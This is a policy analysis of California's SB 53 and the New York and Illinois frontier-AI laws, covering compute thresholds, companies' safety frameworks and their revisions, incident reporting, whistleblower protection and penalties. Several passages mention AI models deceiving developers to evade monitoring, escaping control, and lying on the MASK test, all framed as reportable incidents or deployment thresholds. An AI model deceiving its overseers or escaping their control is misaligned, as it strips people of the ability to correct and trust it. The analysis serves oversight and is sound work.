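The laws are meant to address what a model can do, but training compute measures only how much computation went into training it. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. There is some evidence that larger models are not always more capable. Transformer reported that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

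Developers can also stay under a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended law does not. CSIS thinks legislators dropped the clause because it named a single technique and would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. That is a strange reason to drop it, since the law no longer covers distilled models either. A pending bill in Michigan uses spending as its threshold instead. It covers developers that spend over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all their models in a year. CSIS sees this as an attempt to cover efficient models like DeepSeek's R1.

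Models with openly available weights make the problem more pressing, because the developer cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. A capability that worries a leading laboratory may therefore be free to download several months later. If the company releasing it earns less than $500 million a year, SB 53 does not require it to have a safety framework, even when the model is above the compute threshold. This weakness comes from the revenue test, because revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the paperwork but a poor guide to how dangerous their models are.

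The case for compute thresholds is mainly practical. More compute tends to produce better benchmark results, though the relationship is loose. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, whereas it can measure dangerous capabilities only once there is a model to test. A high threshold also spares small firms without a debate over exemptions. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 3.4 × 10^25 operations. At similar prices, a run at California's threshold would cost roughly $100 million, which few start-ups can afford. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold will protect small firms less, and they will rely more on the revenue test.

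A lower threshold would cover more small but capable models, and more small companies. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting the threshold at 10^25 FLOPs. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he added that the costs could give better-funded laboratories an advantage, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. The worry has some basis, although "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration for now. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models at or above 10^25 included some from Inflection and Mistral, which are far smaller than Google. How much such firms would have to do depends on whether the law also has a revenue or spending test,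 and at what level.

Supporters of thresholds also point out that governments can change them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can adopt them. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by regulation. Rep. Trahan's office describes no power to lower them, so this would help if the thresholds came to cover too many ordinary models, but not if a small model proved dangerous. The European AI Office can address that case by designating a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk.

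*Trust but Verify* treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California still faces in carrying out the law. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. At present they mostly can't, because SB 53 doesn't require transparency reports to state training compute, and a developer that stays just below the threshold need not publish anything. A one-line declaration of training compute from every developer above 10^25 operations would largely fix this, and would be almost no burden unless developers regard the number as a trade secret.

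## What the published framework must contain and what it binds the developer to

A company that meets both the compute test and the revenue test must publish a safety framework. The framework must cover subjects set by the state, but the company decides what to promise on each. Breaking those promises violates the law. An analysis for the California Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch", which fairly describes the list of subjects.

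### The ten subjects

SB 53, in the copy on AGORA, requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects:

1. Standards: how it builds national and international standards, and practices the industry agrees on, into the framework.
2. Thresholds: how it defines the capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it checks whether a model has them.
3. Mitigations: what it does about the risks it finds.
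4. Review: how it reconsiders the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.
5. Outside assessors: how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.
6. Updates: what leads it to revise the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
7. Security: how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, including by its own staff.
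8. Incidents: how it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them.
9. Internal governance: how it makes sure that its staff carry out these processes.
10. Internal use: how it manages the risks of models it uses in-house, including a model that gets around human oversight.

The fourth and tenth subjects mention internal use because SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company. Without them, a developer could use a very capable model for its own research for months before having to address that use in its framework.

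The word "approaches" is loose enough that a developer that never uses outside assessors could probably satisfy the fifth item by saying so. If the framework omitted the subject, it would not comply, and publishing a non-compliant framework is itself a violation.

None of the ten items specifies a number, a test or a level of safety. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that legislators also removed requirements to disclose testing as they narrowed the bill.

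The second, third and fourth items matter most. Together they cover the thresholds and planned responses that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to the same report, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. A good framework therefore also states what the developer will do when test results are unclear, but SB 53 does not require this.

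### Writing, implementing, complying and publishing

The statute does not define the four verbs in its central sentence (write, publish, implement and comply), but an example shows how they differ. Suppose a framework promises that a named safety officer will approve every release. The company writes the rule by putting it in the document and publishes it by making the document easy to find on its website. It implements the rule by appointing the officer and building the approval into its release process. It complies if the officer actually approves each release. If the company releases a model without that approval, it has written, published and implemented the rule but has not complied with it.

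SB 53's penalty clause does not separately list failure to implement a framework. This probably matters little, because a company that never appointed the officer its framework calls for would violate that framework at the first release.

SB 53 does not require the developer to get approval for the framework or send it to a state agency. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that leads to no changes is lawful.

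### Changing and redacting the text

A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. The statute doesn't define "material". It also sets no waiting period and doesn't prevent the new version from being weaker than the old one.

The duty is still an improvement on what companies did before. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that a company had replaced without assigning a new version number. Most of the differences were trivial. But in early 2025 Meta removed a few words from its statement of scope, so that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. Under SB 53, Meta would have to publish such a change with a justification.

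SB 53 doesn't make clear which version of a framework binds a developer during the 30 days it has to publish a change. A developer could loosen a promise on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the looser version on 30 June. The version still published on 2 June probably binds the company that day, because the law requires a company to comply with a framework that it also publishes. Leaving the old promise on the website while ignoring it might also break the ban on misleading statements. But a company could reply that the law plainly allows for some changes to take effect before the public sees them.

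Developers may also redact parts of a framework when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Nobody checks beforehand whether a redaction is necessary. Some redactions have good reasons, since a detailed list of biological weapons tests could help someone trying to build such weapons. But the public can't hold a company to a redacted threshold, even if the Attorney General can.

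### Meta's "high" threshold

Meta rates the risk of each model. Under the previous version of its framework, Meta rated a model high-risk if it gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Under the current version, from April 2026, if tests made before any safeguards are in place suggest that a model is high-risk, "we will not deploy the model externally unless we have strong additional evidence" about its safeguards, as quoted by Zhu. The evidence must show that the safeguards withstand deliberate attacks well enough to reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

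The table gives the likely legal position in several hypothetical cases, judging only by the quoted promise and the statute. In all of them, Meta has trained a model above the compute threshold, so SB 53 covers the company, and early tests of a new model suggest a high risk.

| What Meta does next | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Releases the model without testing its safeguards | A breach, because Meta has no evidence about them |
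| Has its own staff attack the safeguards for a week, finds no way through and releases the model | Arguable, because it turns on what counts as "strong" evidence |
| Uses the model only inside the company | No breach, because this promise concerns external deployment |
| Publishes a weaker promise with reasons, then releases the model | No breach |

If Meta skipped the early tests, no result could indicate a high risk, so this promise would never apply. Skipping them would break the law only if Meta had promised elsewhere in the framework to run them.

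The second case is probably the most likely, and it would be hard for a state lawyer to win. Meta would have real evidence and its own experts who would call that evidence strong. The state would have to show that the evidence fell short of a standard that Meta wrote but never defined. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

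Meta has already used its freedom to revise its framework. In April, it replaced the label "Do not release" for high-risk models with "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu classes this as a weakening, but also partly a strengthening. The change may be smaller than the labels suggest, because the old text also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate. SB 53 was already in force in April and did not prohibit the change.

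The public can read the new text and Meta's changelog, which records this change in one clear line. Zhu counted 81 material changes in the revision, most of them new commitments. The changelog identified 27, vaguely indicated another 20 and did not mention 34. Readers can find the rest by comparing the two versions, but only if they have a copy of the old one, which SB 53 doesn't require Meta to keep online. The law also doesn't give the public the test results that would show whether a safeguard held.

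Meta's changelog is fairly typical. Zhu examined eight revisions for which companies gave some explanation, and found that the companies failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes. In about half of those cases, the company mentioned the change only in general terms, such as by saying that its safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Companies were also less likely to identify a weakened commitment than a strengthened one.

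SB 53 requires a justification, but a company can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would be enough, and Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions. This would take developers almost no work, and it's hard to see a good argument against it.

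### What a number adds

xAI's framework of December 2025 had a much firmer threshold. It allowed xAI to deploy a system only if the system was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. If a model had scored 55% and xAI had released it anyway, the Attorney General could have proved a breach with one figure.

The June 2026 version dropped the number. xAI now uses "systemic risk acceptance criteria", with a safety margin, to decide whether each risk is acceptable. It is hard to think of a release that would clearly break that promise.

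Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation of the June revision, which contained 44 material changes. If the revision was a material modification under SB 53, xAI had to publish its reasons by the end of July. The missing explanation doesn't prove a violation, because the statute doesn't define that term and Zhu may have overlooked a statement. But the 30-day rule ought to help outsiders in cases like this, and so far it doesn't seem to have.

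### Which document is the framework

Some companies now have more than one document about catastrophic risk. Anthropic has kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it added a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In the newer document, Anthropic promises a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update, in wording that Zhu found almost identical to the statute's. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a separate Frontier Governance Framework.

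With two documents, a company could put its ambitious promises in one and its binding promises in the other. Anthropic's commitment on security audits shows how this might work. Until 2026, its scaling policy described plans for audits that Anthropic expected to include periodic, broad testing by independent experts well known in the industry. Anthropic has since removed that passage. Zhu found the nearest equivalent in the compliance framework, which states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic could meet the new wording with much less extensive testing and review.

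The company's choice of label may not determine which documents it must follow. The scaling policy also fits SB 53's definition of a framework, so the Attorney General could argue that a developer must comply with both documents. The developer would reply that it published one to meet the legal duty and that the other is voluntary. The developer's reading seems more natural, but the statute supports either.

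Even a voluntary policy has some legal effect, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer claims about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its scaling policy, it might not be liable for breaching its framework, but it could violate the ban by claiming to have kept the promise.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois list the same ten subjects and have the same rules on annual reviews, changes and redactions. However, the amended bill from the New York State Senate (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. "Handles" suggests actions rather than views. A framework that said only that the company takes weight security seriously might satisfy California's requirement, but it would be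 hard to defend in New York.

In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can add to the statute's requirements. It may make rules to carry out the law and may consider further publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as the bill's example of a duty to send frameworks to the office. The office could probably also define "in detail", and so set minimum contents for each of the ten subjects. It's less clear that it could tell companies where to set their thresholds, because its power covers the publication of information.

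No California agency has a similar power over what goes into a framework. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make rules only about whom the law covers, and the legislature removed that power. The text the Illinois Senate passed follows California's wording and gives the state agency no power to add to what a framework must contain. It relies instead on a yearly outside audit.

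The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a national standard in practice, since developers will operate in all three states. A company that wants one national framework will have to write it to New York's wording, so one state office's rules could determine how specific American frameworks are.

### How specific the frameworks are

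A company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording, because the company can break a promise that it "will" do something but can't break a statement that it "may" do it. Researchers have measured how much of each kind of wording the frameworks contain.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for not mentioning the subject to 100% for exemplary treatment. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm commitment. One researcher initially scored most criteria and another scored those on governance, before two more checked all the scores for consistency.

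Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers also calculated the score for a framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best existing answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
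| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The combined score of 54% is three times the median, so most companies could improve a good deal by borrowing text that a rival has already published. This is evidence against the claim that they can't be more specific. Borrowing would not fill every gap, though. All twelve companies scored 0%, for example, on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. The potential gain is largest in governance, probably because banks and airlines worked out long ago how to organise risk committees and internal audits. Nobody has an equally mature method for deciding how much risk from an AI model is tolerable.

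The scoring criteria are deliberately ambitious, and many go beyond anything SB 53 requires, so a low score does not mean that a framework is unlawful. A framework can also lose marks for omitting a subject rather than treating it vaguely. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, a role disclosed in the study. A company with careful staff but a thin document would score badly.

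Companies did relatively well on defining a procedure for approving or stopping a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, although the study found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. They did far worse on mitigations for models that might escape human control, where the median score was 6%. The law may therefore have more force where a framework sets out a definite step, such as sending a particular report to a committee before a launch, because a company would find it hard to justify skipping it.

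Companies have left themselves ways to bypass their own safety procedures. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on dangerous capabilities, but the company's leaders can decide without the group.

### Whether the law makes frameworks vaguer

Most of the scored texts date from before SB 53 took effect, so the low scores can't be a result of the law. Revisions are better evidence. Zhu compared each commitment across successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, threshold or strength, or the consequence of a test result. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

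Some revisions have clearly made frameworks less specific or weakened their commitments. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set one threshold at a substantial acceleration in AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025, DeepMind replaced the figure and dates with a reference to "historical rates", while describing its threshold definitions as "sharpened" in the announcement. In early 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August its framework stated only that xAI may do so.

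These examples fit the prediction that companies will avoid firm promises, but both come from before the law was in force. If legal liability were the main cause, weakening should have become more common in 2026. In Zhu's data it became slightly less common, falling from 78% of changed commitments in revisions before 1 January 2026 to 72% in later ones. Companies may have begun preparing for the law earlier, and a dozen revisions are too few to settle the question. Still, companies clearly weaken their commitments even without a law pushing them to.

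The 75% figure also leaves out the 173 new commitments Zhu counted. With those included, the revisions added or strengthened slightly more commitments than they weakened or removed. But a trivial new commitment may have replaced an important one. The coding is also open to some doubt, because AI models did the first round under Zhu's instructions and no second person coded the changes independently. When models repeated the coding, their results agreed well on the direction of each change, but less well on whether the company had announced it.

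### Three replies to the problem of vague promises

The first reply is that concern for reputation will keep companies' frameworks specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research showing that companies often respond to public ratings, especially if their standing affects hiring or relations with regulators. A company that publishes a vague framework now gets a low score beside a rival's higher one.

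Anthropic's February 2026 revision suggests both the strength and the limit of this pressure. The company withdrew its promise to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe. It published an explanation of more than 14,000 words, so it evidently felt that it owed the public one. But concern for its reputation did not make it keep the promise, and by Zhu's count the explanation did not mention 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, even in general terms.

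Supporters can also point to the ban on materially false or misleading statements, which covers a company's claims about catastrophic risk and its own compliance. The ban stops a company from publishing a legally cautious framework while making bolder safety claims to customers. It does much less to prevent vagueness, because vague statements are rarely false. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" and later says it has, the public learns very little, but the company probably hasn't misled anyone. The exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements protects it further.

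Rules on minimum contents would deal with the problem more directly. New York's office could require companies to state, for every threshold, the test that measures it, the result that counts as crossing it, who then decides, and what follows. This would go a little beyond pure disclosure, but the company would still choose the level and judge what is safe, and the SaferAI scores suggest that companies could manage much of it now. The main risk is that a company would choose measures because they are easy to pass. Such a rule would have kept a number in xAI's framework, but it would also have allowed the one xAI chose, under which a model could lie in 49% of its answers on the test and still be fit for release.

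## Reports on new models, incidents and internal use

A framework sets out what a developer plans to do. The remaining duties concern new model releases, incidents, and staff use of models that nobody outside the company can see. California's rules, described below, also protect some employees who report dangers.

| Report | Who makes it | Who receives it | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
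| Transparency report | Every frontier developer; large ones add risk assessments | Anyone, on the company's website | Day of release | Yes, with redactions |
| Critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No |
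| Employee's report | Staff who work on the risk of such incidents, if they choose | Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company | None | No |

New York and Illinois copied most of this but set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. All three states fine only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under it. In Illinois, the reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties.

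### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish seven facts about a new model: the company's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company could compile this list quickly, and only the restrictions have much to do with safety.

Large developers must also summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under their framework, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. Readers can then compare the tests a company promised with the tests it ran. For example, if a company promised to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but its report covers only the first two, readers can see that the third is missing. But a summary can leave out scores and methods, and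 a company that promised few tests will have little to summarise.

California lets companies include all this in a larger document, such as the system card, or technical report, that leading developers already publish with a new model. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then collect them all automatically, but without common headings or measures, they would still have to compare prose.

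A developer may publish the report when it releases the model, so outsiders get no time to object beforehand. Supplying a model to even one customer counts as deployment, but giving it to outside evaluators doesn't. A company that offered a model with strong hacking abilities only to a few trusted security firms would have to publish a report about it straight away.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that names Representative Jay Obernolte as its introducer, would make an exception when security requires a confidential release. The developer could send its report to the Commerce Department and publish it later. The department would also set criteria for when a modified model needs a new report, a judgement the states leave to each developer's framework.

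### Which incidents count

California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

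Only the fourth category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The second probably requires harm above the statutory thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital's computers and caused $20 million in losses but no injuries, the developer would probably not have to report the attack.

The report is short and contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a plain description. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, but the authorities are only required to review those from developers.

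### When the clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York's final RAISE Act, contained in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, with a report due only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders negotiated the shorter deadline and the earlier trigger.

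The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose engineers find strong evidence in logs on 1 March that a model has been deceiving its monitors, and they confirm it on 20 March. In New York the report is due by 4 March if the logs are enough for a reasonable belief. In California the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would make the report due by 4 April. The state could reply that the company discovered it when engineers found the logs, which would make the report due by 16 March. The statute doesn't settle which reading is correct.

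Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report once they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Levi and colleagues note that developers must report to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General. A company that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline from 2027.

An early report will often be incomplete, but all three laws let a developer amend it later. This answers much of the objection that three days is too short to establish the facts.

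If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, each state requires the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. That authority may be the police or a public safety agency able to act on the danger, and need not be the office that collects ordinary reports.

State officials may also let companies comply with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. Davis Polk found no such federal rule when it reviewed New York's final law. If one appears, New York will still require copies of the federal reports. California's law doesn't require copies, so the state's emergency office might stop receiving reports from companies that choose to follow the federal rule.

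### If someone steals the weights and hurts nobody

Suppose intruders copy a frontier model's weights from a developer's servers, and the developer finds out the next day. The intruders can now run the model on their own machines and try to remove its safeguards, but so far they have hurt nobody.

In California, the developer doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The first category covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) likewise summarises this category as death or injury from the misuse of weights. The second category doesn't apply because no catastrophic risk has materialised yet. One could call the theft a loss of control, but the third category also requires death or injury. The fourth concerns deception by the model, whereas people carried out this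 theft.

New York and Illinois have the same condition, so the same answer applies. New York's legislators had earlier passed a broader duty. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* said reportable incidents under the 2025 bill could include breaches by outside attackers.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the injury condition for reporting both unauthorised access to weights and loss of control. It would give the developer 72 hours to report a theft of weights to the Commerce Department.

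| Event | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights and hurt nobody | No report | Report within 72 hours |
| Months later, someone uses the stolen model to injure a person | Report after the developer learns of the injury | Report already due after the theft |
| A model escapes its developer's control and hurts nobody | Report only if it meets the deception test | Report within 72 hours |
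| A model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception | No report | No report |

The states' 24-hour rule doesn't require the company to report the theft either. It covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't apply even if the thieves announced an attack for the following day. The company could still call the police. It would have to report the theft if it had committed to doing so in its framework, but none of the three laws requires that commitment.

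This is a serious weakness because early warning is especially valuable after a theft. The developer can't recall the copy, and the authorities may have only a short time before someone uses it. Reporting thresholds are usually set high so that officials aren't overwhelmed by minor reports. The federal definition does create some of that risk, because "unauthorized access" could include an employee who opens a weights file with the wrong permissions. A duty to report any copying of the weights by an outsider would avoid most trivial reports and still cover this theft.

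SB 53's chapter on employees contains a second, wider definition of a critical safety incident. Under it, a theft of weights counts if it results in damage to or loss of property, even without injury. This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't add to what the company must report.

### Models that only the developer uses

A company's own use of a model isn't deployment, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report. The state is meant to learn about the risks of that use from the periodic summaries.

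In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule in writing. In New York, a different schedule needs the agreement of the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also provides for its agency's agreement.

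The words "any assessment" could greatly reduce the reporting burden. A company that assessed nothing new in a quarter can argue that it has nothing to summarise, which would avoid some of the pointless filings that the Reason Foundation fears. But this reading would also let a company report less by assessing less, unless its framework commits it to regular assessments.

California's statute also gives the state almost no instructions for handling the summaries. The California Legislature required the emergency office to review developers' incident reports, but did not require anyone to read the summaries, even if one contains a worrying assessment. It allowed officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, legislators and federal government, but did not mention the summaries. It also did not include them in the office's required annual report.

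The other texts are better on this point. The New York State Senate bill lets the new office share the summaries with other government bodies, and the FRONTIER Act would require a federal official to review them. California could fix the omission by adding a sentence.

### Why the public doesn't see the reports

All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws, so officials don't have to release them to anyone who requests them. The California Legislature had to justify this, because the state constitution protects access to official records. Its stated reason is that publishing such reports could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident. A report might, for example, describe a weakness that let a model escape monitoring and that the developer hasn't yet fixed. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because their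 lawyers will worry less that a frank account could hurt the share price.

The public will get much less information. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Because there are perhaps five to ten large developers, readers may be able to guess which company a report describes unless it leaves out so much detail that they learn little beyond the number of incidents.

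Because incident reports are confidential, a hospital choosing between two models can't use them to find out whether one has deceived its developer's monitors. Another laboratory that trains its models in a similar way may not hear of the problem. Outsiders also can't judge whether the state responded properly, or compare a company's report with its public claims about safety. The developer can publish its own account, but it has little reason to do so if the incident is embarrassing.

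The safety argument for secrecy is strong until a weakness is fixed and much less so afterwards, but the exemptions have no end date. States could publish the developer's name, the date and the category of each incident after, say, six months, and keep technical details secret for longer. Companies would be somewhat warier of reporting borderline cases, but customers would learn far more than they would from an anonymous total.

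Two of the exemptions also contain apparent drafting mistakes. New York's exemption refers to internal-use summaries under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Illinois's exemption covers employees' reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read both as the legislators intended, but an employee deciding whether to report an employer might not want to rely on that.

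### Employees who report dangers

Companies write all the reports described so far, so the state depends on their candour. The main alternative source of information is employees. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that employees can detect risks significantly better than a regulator could. Fear of retaliation keeps some of them quiet, which is why the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls a ban on retaliation an efficient way to encourage people to come forward. *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes such protections as "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". "Light-touch" seems right, since a company that doesn't punish its staff for speaking has little to do beyond giving notices and running a reporting channel.

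California already protected employees who reported violations of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identified two gaps. The older statute didn't cover serious dangers that broke no law, and companies could use broad confidentiality agreements to undermine any whistleblower statute that didn't make such agreements unenforceable. SB 53 addresses both gaps, but only for a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

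Such an employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The list excludes journalists and the Office of Emergency Services, whereas Illinois includes its emergency agency.

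Employees can enforce the protection in court. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Illinois's act has no equivalent provisions, though the state's general Whistleblower Act still applies.

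If a company has broken no law, SB 53 protects a member of its biological-risk team who reports strong evidence that a model could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not an employee who builds the billing system and reports the same evidence. If the company has skipped a test that its framework promised, both are protected. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that breaking the act's requirements violates California law, and any employee may report that. A specific framework therefore protects more whistleblowers than a vague one, because it gives them clearer violations to report.

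Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late concessions on the bill limited protection to select safety staff and to cases of serious harm or extreme risk. The bill changed on 29 August 2025 and again by 5 September, with dozens of additions and deletions. According to the same outlet's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a spokesman for the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions.

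It is unclear who asked for which change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. The newspaper obtained letters in which opponents strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. Industry pressure is therefore a plausible explanation, but the letters went to other committees and don't show who wrote the final edits.

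Critics of the result still see some value in it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure internal channel and the requirement to tell employees their rights. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, find the protections inadequate as written but think the state could improve them through interpretation. How many people the law covers could depend heavily on the word "addressing". The law covers many more people if the word includes an engineer who fixes a flaw in a model's safeguards than if it means only staff with risk in their job title.

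Another weak point is that AI companies give employees much of their pay in shares, which a company might withhold as punishment. AIWI notes that legislation doesn't explicitly protect this kind of pay, although courts have compensated employees for lost equity in some cases.

California lets the company keep the theft of the weights from the state, but under the state's whistleblower provisions, a security engineer who guards the weights could report it to the Attorney General. The engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's handling of the model had created a specific and substantial danger, which would be easier to show for a model known to help with biological weapons. Davis Polk notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety,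 so the engineer would have some protection, but the RAISE Act would not give them a right to an anonymous reporting channel inside the company.

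## Enforcement and the first year of compliance

Only California's Attorney General can sue developers for civil penalties under SB 53, though the law firm Steptoe notes that employees who suffer retaliation for whistleblowing can bring their own cases. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in 2027, so all the evidence from the first year comes from California.

### What the state can punish

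Under *§ 22757.15* of the California Business and Professions Code (2025), the state can fine a large developer for four kinds of failure:

1. not publishing a required document or not sending it to the state, or supplying one that doesn't meet the law's requirements
2. not reporting a critical safety incident
3. not following its own framework
4. making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, about how it manages that risk, or about whether it follows its framework

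The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements applies only to the last of these. Legislators added the exception late, according to the California Assembly analysis. Suppose a company tests its safeguards thoroughly and announces that they stop people from getting help with biological weapons, and a week later a hobbyist gets around them. The exception protects the announcement even though it was wrong. If the company had run no tests, its executives might still have believed the announcement, but the exception would not apply because their belief would not have been reasonable.

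An honest mistake is no defence to the other three failures, but it may lower the fine, because the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

### How much a fine would hurt

The state can recover at most $1 million per violation. Some explainers still cite $10 million, the maximum in an earlier version of the bill. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the reduction among the late amendments.

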